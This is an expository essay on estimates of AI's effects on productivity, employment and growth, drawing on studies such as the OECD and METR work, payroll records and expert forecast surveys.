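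In the OECD paper *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) estimate that AI will add between 0.25 and 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth. For each industry, they multiply a task-level gain of 30 per cent by the industry's exposure to AI and by the share of firms that will use it. They base that share, 23 per cent for slow adoption and 40 per cent for fast, on how quickly US firms took up electricity, computers and the internet.

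Simple multiplication shows roughly how they get from Acemoglu's result to their own. The exposure figures of 36 and 50 per cent in this table are inferred by working backwards from the published estimates. They stand in for the detailed industry figures and for the way savings in one industry lower costs in others.

| Change | Exposed | Adoption | Saving | Share of costs affected | TFP gain, points a year |
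|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.07 |
| Saving applies to all costs | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 100% | 0.12 |
| Slightly larger saving | 19.9% | 23% | 30% | 100% | 0.14 |
| Broader exposure | 36% | 23% | 30% | 100% | 0.25 |
| Faster adoption | 36% | 40% | 30% | 100% | 0.43 |
| More capable AI | 50% | 40% | 30% | 100% | 0.60 |

In both tables, exposure makes the largest difference. It multiplies the result by 3 for Aghion and Bunel and by about 2.5 for the OECD team, while faster or more profitable adoption multiplies it by 2.2 and 1.7. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) attributes to Cunningham the view that economists disagree mainly about how fast AI's capabilities will advance, and these results fit that view. But adoption makes nearly as large a difference as exposure, and all these studies use the same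 formula, which leaves little room for other kinds of disagreement.

The saving of 30 per cent may be too low. Filippucci, Gal and Schief point out in their *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"* that earlier papers treated a 40 per cent cut in the time a task takes as a 40 per cent gain in productivity, but someone who needs only 60 per cent of the time can do 67 per cent more in a day. When they converted seven studies to the same measure, the average gain rose from 37 to 57 per cent. Without the studies of programming, it was 41 per cent.

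### Estimates from 2026

Most newer estimates are higher than Acemoglu's. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, apply their method to 65 US industries and estimate that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. The estimated gains are largest in services that depend on knowledge and smallest in manual work.

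A related study, *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), covers the OECD and G20 economies and accounts for trade. In its central scenario, AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did, and adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in real income per person, depending on the country. A country that hardly uses AI still benefits from cheaper imports, but its exporters lose customers to foreign competitors that use it.

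Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, start from investment instead of tasks. They calculate that software and software research accounted for half of US labour productivity growth, which averaged 2 per cent a year from 2017 to 2024. Jonathan Haskel, one of the team, estimates in the abstract of a talk, MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*, that in the long run AI would add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. Their method avoids exposure ratings, but much of the software in the historical figures had nothing to do with AI.

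Anthropic's estimate is higher still, at 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year, according to *AI Economics*. The company applied much the same accounting as Acemoglu to records of what people do with its Claude models. Using these records is an improvement on asking judges because they show which tasks people actually give to AI. But people tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high figure.

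Some recent estimates are still small. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI will make US GDP 1.5 per cent larger by 2035 and 3.7 per cent larger by 2075.

Labour productivity usually rises more than TFP, because firms that become more productive also buy more equipment for each worker. The OECD team's 2024 range of 0.25 to 0.6 points for TFP, for example, corresponds to 0.4 to 0.9 points for labour productivity. Allowing for this difference, the higher estimates from 2026 put AI's effect on growth in the same range as that of computers or electricity. An economist who accepts these estimates could therefore agree with the common claim about AI without expecting a new industrial revolution.

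### When the slowest tasks set the pace

A large productivity gain in some industries may do little for the whole economy. In the United States, the productivity of computer and electronics manufacturing rose by around 800 per cent between 1995 and 2007, according to Filippucci and colleagues. Yet the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2 to 1.7 per cent, because its products became much cheaper. As fast-improving industries shrink as a share of spending, overall growth depends increasingly on the slow ones, which economists call the Baumol effect.

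The size of the effect depends on how easily people can replace one kind of good with another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, people need the two kinds in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. If σ is 1, they buy so much more of whatever gets cheaper that its share of spending stays the same. In the simple economy that Filippucci and colleagues describe in their appendix, suppose AI makes a share *s* of the economy *k* times as productive, and workers can move freely between industries. Output is then multiplied by

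[*s* × *k*^(σ−1) + (1 − *s*)]^(1/(σ−1))

or by *k*^*s* when σ is exactly 1. The table shows the result when AI improves half of the economy. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Improvement in half the economy | Output if σ = 0 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 2.3 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 3.8 times | 32 times |

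When tasks must be done in fixed proportions, output can never more than double, however good AI becomes. Much high-stakes work is like this. If a surgeon spends a fifth of the week on notes and letters, and AI takes over all of it, the surgeon has time for at most a quarter more operations, even if the notes and letters are perfect.

The OECD team's scenarios include this problem. Their estimate is lower when AI's benefits are concentrated in a few industries, people want little more of what those industries sell, and workers can't easily change industry. The team asks, for instance, whether people would buy all the extra legal services that AI would let lawyers supply. The estimate is higher when robots extend AI to manual work, because fewer industries then hold the rest back.

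In the appendix's model, keeping workers in the industries where AI has raised productivity most reduces total output. The extra goods can be sold only at ever lower prices, while industries where productivity has grown more slowly remain short of staff. If half the clerks in an insurance office retrained as nurses, for example, the country would have nearly as much insurance and much more nursing.

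The Baumol effect could also be weaker for AI than it was for computers. Eloundou and colleagues found little connection between an industry's exposure to language models and its productivity growth over the previous decade. AI might therefore raise productivity in some industries where it has long grown slowly, instead of in those where it already grows quickly.

### If AI also does the research

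All the estimates so far, except those of Bontadini's team, treat AI mainly as a cheaper way of doing existing work. Aghion and Bunel explain that these gains end once every firm has adopted AI. If AI also helps people find new ideas, it could raise the growth rate permanently. Aghion and Bunel leave this effect out of their figures because they think it is too hard to quantify.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed the possibility in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In models of this kind, research raises productivity, and higher productivity pays for more research. People limit this loop at present, because a richer country can't produce many more scientists at short notice, and new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If machines could do the research, a richer country could simply build more of them. A simplified version of the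 loop is

growth rate of productivity = *c* × *A*^θ

where *A* is the level of productivity, *c* is a constant and θ measures whether the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If θ is 0, growth is steady, and if it is negative, growth slows down. If θ is positive, growth keeps accelerating. Suppose productivity growth starts at 2 per cent a year and θ is 1, so that the growth rate doubles whenever productivity does. Productivity then doubles in 25 years, again in twelve and a half, and again in just over six. After 50 years the formula gives infinity, which only means that something the formula leaves out, such as energy or raw materials, would have stopped the process earlier.

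Karger and colleagues summarise the main work on these models. Trammell and Korinek reviewed the theory in 2023 and found that growth could accelerate if AI automated both production and research. In 2024 Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of "explosive growth" by 2100 at about 50 per cent, assuming someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. Anyone who doubts that assumption would put the chance lower. Very fast growth would not necessarily be good for workers. Korinek has also modelled an economy in which productivity grows by more than 18 per cent a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains.

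The main counter-argument is the Baumol effect again, applied to research. Growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve", as Aghion, Jones and Jones put it (quoted by Filippucci and colleagues). AI can propose millions of new materials, but Aghion and Bunel point out that somebody still has to make and test them. If research needs its tasks in fixed proportions and AI does half of them instantly, research becomes only twice as fast.

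Those who expect explosive growth can reply that AI will go on to do more than half of the work. With fixed proportions, the maximum speed-up is 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of the work that AI does. The maximum is 2 when AI does half the work, 10 when it does nine tenths and 100 when it does 99 per cent. The limit disappears only at 100 per cent. Small disagreements about the last few tasks therefore lead to enormous differences in forecasts, whereas they would hardly change the result of Acemoglu's formula.

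Many of those last tasks are likely to be in high-stakes work. A drug trial takes as long as patients take to recover or relapse, and a regulator may refuse to let a machine decide that the drug is safe. Mathematics has far fewer steps like these, so it could speed up enormously while medical research remains limited by the length of trials.

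## Measured effects of AI on productivity and employment

The 27 per cent labour saving in Acemoglu's growth estimate comes from two early studies. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group took about 40 per cent less time, and graders rated their work higher. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour. In both studies, the weaker or less experienced workers gained most.

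*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports that most later studies find gains of 15 to 50 per cent on individual tasks. Much of the best evidence is about programmers, who took up AI early and whose software records almost everything they do. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues) combines three company experiments covering 4,867 developers in total. Developers with an early code-completion tool finished 26 per cent more tasks, though the margin of error allows for a gain of anywhere from about 6 to 46 per cent.

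### How much faster programmers felt, and how much faster they were

In a stricter trial, METR, which tests AI systems, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their own large software projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed real bugs and features they wanted to work on and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. Because they defined each task before knowing whether they could use AI for it, they could not make AI look productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

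The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result.

| Estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The measured result is uncertain because the study had so few programmers, and it ranges from 2 to 39 per cent more time. Even a 2 per cent increase would contradict all four estimates. Here, AI experts greatly overestimated how much AI would help people at work, though they have often underestimated how well it would do on benchmarks.

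Screen recordings suggest where the time went. With AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code, far better than the AI. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help much more.

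The models in that trial are now nearly two years out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the original group took 18 per cent less time with AI (range: 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new group took 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both ranges include zero, so AI could have had no effect on either group's speed.

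METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the experiment missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take AI two hours and a person twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

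Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it easy to do things that were not worth doing before. A researcher might build an elaborate data display in an hour instead of a week, but it may add little to the research.

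Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect published work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. In retrospect, respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the programmers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI than without it. The two groups were different people doing different work, but the trial is a good reason not to accept such estimates without measurement.

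### From written code to finished software

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026.

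AI may not explain the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among other developers at the company whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and by about 46 per cent at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. The rest of the doubling was an increase shared by all developers at the same time, which could have come from AI, for example through automated reviewers, or from something else the company did. If developers' own decisions about when to use AI did not distort the comparison, AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.1.

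The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. But the company was an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limit on spending. Its monthly bill for one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. The gain from starting to use AI was 44 per cent in projects begun since 2022 but only 12 per cent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which experienced programmers worked on old projects.

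The extra code had to go through review. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Software now reviewed 84 per cent of pull requests. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but this measure misses faults that take months to appear. A hospital that used AI to draft twice as many treatment plans would also have to find more doctors to check them or accept less careful checks, and a missed error could kill a patient.

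Demirer and colleagues measured effects at later stages, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic completion, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

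| Measure | Output after adoption, as a multiple of before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

Developers who adopted AI saved 180 per cent more sets of changes but released only 30 per cent more software. The figure for releases covers only developers who had released something shortly before adopting AI, so it excludes people who released their first program with AI's help. It also counts each release once, however many features it contains. Still, Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in app marketplaces. New apps have become more common since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces they examined, but ratings and downloads suggest that people did not spend more time or effort on new apps overall.

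Their explanation is that each stage of production needs both the output of the previous stage and further human work, such as reviewing code or preparing it for users. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, σ, at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer's time. Suppose the two matter equally at the start and the amount of human work stays fixed. If the previous stage produces *k* times as much, the next stage produces

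[½ × *k*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½]^(σ/(σ−1))

times as much. With σ at 0.25, the first exponent is −3 and the second is −1/3. The equal weights are invented for illustration, but the calculation shows how quickly a gain can shrink:

| Increase in code written | Increase one stage later | Two stages later | Three stages later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 21% | 9% | 4% |
| 10 times | 26% | 10% | 5% |

Writing ten times as much code is hardly better than writing twice as much, because reviewers can't keep up even with twice as much. A company could reduce this loss somewhat by moving people from writing code to reviewing it, and AI that could review code reliably would reduce it further. The size of the loss depends partly on how quickly companies reorganise. Demirer and colleagues caution that their figures may not apply outside software.

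### Young workers in exposed occupations

Employment records can help show whether companies that produce more with AI hire fewer people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. The study divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, and tracked employment in each group from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

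By June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed groups. Older workers had no comparable gap.

The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a fall of 13 per cent. That figure is still widely quoted, but it came from a different calculation, which adjusted for changes affecting whole firms. On the new measure the gap was already 15 per cent then, so it has grown by four percentage points in about a year, not the six implied by comparison with the 13 per cent figure.

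The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissing more of them. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks to AI instead of using it to help with their own work. Both findings are what one would expect if AI were taking over the routine tasks that employers used to give beginners.

Young workers' employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the difference. It fell to 9 points when they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, and to 8 points, which could be due to chance, when they also adjusted for remote work and sensitivity to interest rates. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had also followed different paths before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic.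 The gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll records.

The adjustment for education is hard to interpret. Employers may want fewer young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the unadjusted figure exaggerates AI's effect. But AI is particularly good at the written knowledge that universities teach, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect. Higher interest rates are a less convincing explanation, because the gap kept growing long after rates peaked.

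### Why other employment studies find less

Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale University's Budget Lab measured how fast the mix of occupations across the whole labour market changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release (Brookings, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*). If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the most exposed occupations should have shrunk as a share of employment. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the change began before AI was widely used, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*. The Budget Lab reached a similar conclusion in early 2026, finding "stability, not major disruption", as Fortune (2026) reported. That October, it again found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

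These findings are compatible with a large gap among young workers, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample. Of these, 57 per cent worked in the two most exposed groups, so an 11 per cent fall in employment among that 57 per cent removes at most about 0.6 per cent of all jobs in the sample over three and a half years. Total employment in the sample grew by 6 per cent in that time, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses.

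The Danish evidence fits less well with AI as the cause. According to Karger and colleagues' summary, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar fall in early-career employment, but it was not strongly linked to whether employers had adopted generative AI. If AI were responsible, we would expect employment to fall more at firms that had adopted it.

Even if it has not adopted AI, a firm might stop recruiting because it expects to use AI soon, or because its customers now use AI instead of paying for its services. Firms that adopt AI may also be growing for other reasons, which would hide job losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention similar problems with comparisons between firms. These possibilities could explain why the link is weak, but they are not evidence that AI caused the fall.

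A 2026 study by Davis compares sectors of the US economy. Karger and colleagues report that employment in sectors highly exposed to AI has lagged behind the rest since late 2022, but that wages there have not fallen. If employers simply needed less labour, there should eventually be downward pressure on wages. They may instead be keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners. That would push up the average wage even if nobody got a rise, because beginners earn less.

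### Graduates looking for work in 2026

The newest US data also appear to conflict. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates who had studied the subjects most exposed to AI had an initial employment rate 5 percentage points lower and earned 13 per cent less, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

By contrast, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. Their unemployment also did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The results were the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployment.

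Fairlie and Wu measure unemployment, while the Census study measures earnings. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop earns less but still counts as employed, so only the earnings data would show the change. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison also includes graduates in every subject, so problems in a few subjects may barely affect the average. The Census result is therefore more informative about graduates in subjects exposed to AI, while Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against a general jobs crisis among young people.

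Irwin and Brown (2026) similarly suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effects may be showing up as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. In a YouGov poll of 1,250 employed Americans in summer 2026, about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 6 per cent said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI and 9 per cent credited AI with a promotion. Jeffrey Dixon, the sociologist who commissioned the poll, notes in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) that it excluded people without a job. Even a poll that included them would miss many people affected by slower hiring, because people who were never hired have no job loss to report.

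### What the measurements leave out

Most of these studies concern programming, customer support and other work done at a computer. The clearest employment result covers an age group with very few fully trained doctors or lawyers, since Americans usually finish law school at about 25 and medical school later. Even a large effect on those professionals would not appear in it. The clinical trials and road-safety records are more direct evidence about high-stakes work, though they measure safety and quality more than output or jobs.

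The payroll records end in June 2026, and the systems people were using then are already out of date. Researchers surveyed in 2023 did not expect machines to be able to do a surgeon's job until after 2050. Stable employment in 2026 is therefore consistent with their forecast, and a shortage of jobs for young programmers does not confirm it.

The fall in hiring could still affect high-stakes work later. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that employment has grown among experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. But those workers gained their experience in entry-level jobs. A law firm that gives its junior lawyers' research to AI may save money for years before it runs short of senior lawyers who can tell when the AI is wrong.

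## What economists and AI company staff expect for the economy

AI's measured effects on output and employment have been small so far, but many economists expect larger ones. The most detailed study of their expectations is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, for which Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, taking eight hours on average. The experts earned $100 an hour and could win prizes for well-argued answers, though not for accurate ones, as in LEAP.

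Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, but only 147 (3 per cent) finished, and 26 of those were then excluded because they did not meet the study's criteria. The remaining economists were more junior and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the list of especially well-known economists. Giving more weight to the under-represented groups changed some long-range employment forecasts but left the overall results much the same.

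### Three scenarios for 2030

The participants read slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, similar to LEAP's, that describe what AI could do rather than how widely it is adopted. AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people. The table gives the economists' average probability for each scenario and the annual growth they expected up to 2030 if that scenario occurred.

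| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Probability | Median growth forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Almost all such jobs that take five days; drive a taxi anywhere a person can | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Most mental and physical tasks, better than people; help in any home or factory | 14.0% | 3.3% |

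The economists thus gave a 61 per cent chance to moderate or rapid progress. But when they did not have to assume any scenario, their median growth forecast was 2.5 per cent a year, barely above the 2.4 per cent of the previous five years. The two answers are consistent, as weighting each growth forecast by its probability shows:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

The result is low because the economists thought even rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. Still, 2.5 per cent is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison. Those eight were all about 2 per cent.

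The forecasts for the middle of the century differ more. Growth is the annual average for 2045 to 2049. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6 per cent at the start of 2025. "AI experts" combines the industry and policy groups.

| Group | Growth | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Participation in 2050 | Participation if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
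| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Karger and colleagues calculate that the extra point of growth from rapid progress would make the US economy 25 per cent larger in 2050 than in the economists' ordinary forecast. But growth of 3.5 per cent is still slower than the average of about 4 per cent between 1951 and 1973, so the economists expected a return to something like the post-war boom rather than a new kind of economy.

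The fall in participation is more striking, though much of it would happen anyway as the population ages. The economists expected participation of 59.2 per cent with slow progress and 4.2 points less with rapid progress. In an adult population of 270 million, that difference is about 11 million people. Karger and colleagues round this to 10 million "lost jobs", although some of those people might stop working because they could afford to. The economists expected unemployment of only 6 per cent in 2050 even with rapid progress, so they evidently thought most people without work would stop looking for it.

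They also expected the gains to be uneven. They forecast that if AI progressed rapidly, the richest tenth of households would own 80 per cent of US wealth in 2050, up from 71 per cent in 2023. Median household income would still rise, from about $81,000 to $100,000 after inflation. Economists mostly favoured limited remedies. Seventy-two per cent supported retraining for displaced workers, but only 14 per cent supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57 per cent of the public.

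The economists expected health professionals, care workers and the armed forces to be among the occupations with the strongest employment growth by 2030, and clerks and assembly workers to be among those that shrink. This ranking hardly changed when they assumed rapid AI progress. Their answers also did not follow the exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, so the economists did not treat exposure as a forecast of job losses.

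### The same questions put to computer scientists

In February 2026, LEAP's panellists answered a shorter version of the survey. The 231 experts included 51 computer scientists, the group closest to the AI researchers in the common claim. Karger and colleagues report the panellists' median answers alongside their own figures.

| LEAP group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2030 if rapid | Growth around 2050 | Growth around 2050 if rapid |
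|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 20% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Computer scientists | 15% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| All experts | 20% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |

The computer scientists thought rapid progress slightly less likely than the economists did, but expected it to have a larger effect. They also disagreed more among themselves. A quarter of them forecast growth of 10 per cent or more around 2050 if AI progress is rapid. At 10 per cent, the economy would double about every seven years. The typical computer scientist on the panel did not expect such growth, and forecast labour-force participation of 61.4 per cent in 2030, the same as the typical economist.

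LEAP's economists gave rapid AI progress a median probability of 20 per cent, compared with 10 per cent among Karger's. The panels had different members, and LEAP's economists answered later than most of Karger's, after several more months of AI progress. The two groups' economic growth forecasts were nevertheless similar, which suggests that expecting faster AI progress does not lead economists to forecast much higher growth.

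### Whether the disagreement is about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). He collects 14 published estimates, which range from 0.07 to 30 extra percentage points of growth a year. In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, he concludes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, Acemoglu and the people who expect explosive growth would largely agree if they assumed the same AI capabilities.

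Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the forecasts into four parts, rather than the two the LEAP team had used. In an invented example, one economist in each of two pairs forecasts growth of 5 per cent and the other forecasts 3 per cent, but the two pairs disagree for different reasons.

| Invented forecaster | Chance of rapid AI | Growth if AI is slow | Growth if AI is rapid | Overall forecast |
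|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1: Ana | 75% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Pair 1: Ben | 25% | 2% | 6% | 3% |
| Pair 2: Cara | 50% | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| Pair 2: Dan | 50% | 2% | 4% | 3% |

Ana and Ben disagree only about how fast AI will progress, so if they learned that progress would be rapid, both would forecast 6 per cent. Cara and Dan agree about how fast AI will progress but disagree about how rapid progress would affect the economy, so if they learned the same thing, their forecasts would be four percentage points apart.

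Forecasters are also unsure of their own answers. Suppose that, even if they knew how fast AI would progress, each of these four would expect to miss the true growth rate by about one point (a standard deviation of 1, and so a variance of 1). The total variance for each pair then has four parts:

| Source of variance | Ana and Ben | Cara and Dan | Karger's economists, growth to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
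| Each person's doubt about growth, given the AI scenario | 1 | 1 | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth, given the AI scenario | 0 | 2 | 16.1% |
| Each person's doubt about which AI scenario will happen | 3 | 4 | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which AI scenario will happen | 1 | 0 | 0.3% |
| Total | 5 | 7 | 100% |

Ana and Ben's overall forecasts are each one point from their average of 4, and one squared is 1, so their disagreement is 1. Cara and Dan's forecasts for rapid AI are each two points from their average of 6. Two squared is 4, but this counts for half, or 2, because they give rapid AI a 50 per cent chance.

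The economists' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what AI would do to the economy, rather than about how far AI will progress. Disagreement about AI's effect on growth accounts for about 16 per cent of the variance in the growth forecasts, and disagreement about AI progress accounts for 0.3 per cent. For labour force participation in 2050, the figures are 40 and 0.2 per cent. Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty, so a typical economist is much less sure of the forecast than the narrow range of medians suggests.

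Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people may picture different AI systems when they read the same scenario, in which case the method would count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. They also merged the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, which probably matters little because the economists' growth forecasts for the two were only 0.6 points apart. The results for 2050 are less reliable because the scenarios stop at 2030. Two economists who agree about AI in 2030 may expect very different AI systems in 2045, and the calculation would count this as disagreement about the economy.

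The result also depends on who answered, because disagreement about AI progress would matter little among people who thought that AI would have little effect on growth. The quarter of economists who thought rapid progress most likely gave it a probability of at least 20 per cent, and the quarter who thought it least likely gave it at most 6.7 per cent. That gap of 13 percentage points changes the overall growth forecast by only 0.13 points if the forecaster expects rapid progress to add one point to growth, but by four points if the forecaster expects it to add 30.

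The highest estimate in Cunningham's (2025) comparison, *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, comes from GATE, a model built by Epoch AI researchers in which AI automates all work within decades. The estimates by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel are far lower, partly because, as Cunningham objects, they effectively assume AI will stop improving. But GATE's economics is also unusual, since growth in the model may exceed 20 per cent when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. Ege Erdil, its lead author, does not personally expect growth of 30 per cent in the next ten years.

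A small pilot study supports Karger and colleagues. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The specialists gave this a 20 per cent chance and the superforecasters 8 per cent. When both groups assumed that AI could outperform researchers on month-long projects, their answers were close, at 20.5 and 18 per cent. But they still disagreed widely about whether faster progress would lead to extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in one year. The exact figures mean little with so few participants.

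### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 US adults. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 per cent of US workers. Among staff, 91 per cent thought AI would be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, as did 39 per cent of the public.

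Comparing people's answers about their own jobs exaggerates how much the two groups disagree about AI. Many people at an AI company write software or do other work at a computer, where AI is strongest, while US workers include nurses, electricians and lorry drivers. An Anthropic programmer and a nurse could agree about AI and still give very different answers about their own work. The two groups still differ widely on Nobel-level discoveries, a question that doesn't depend on the respondent's own job.

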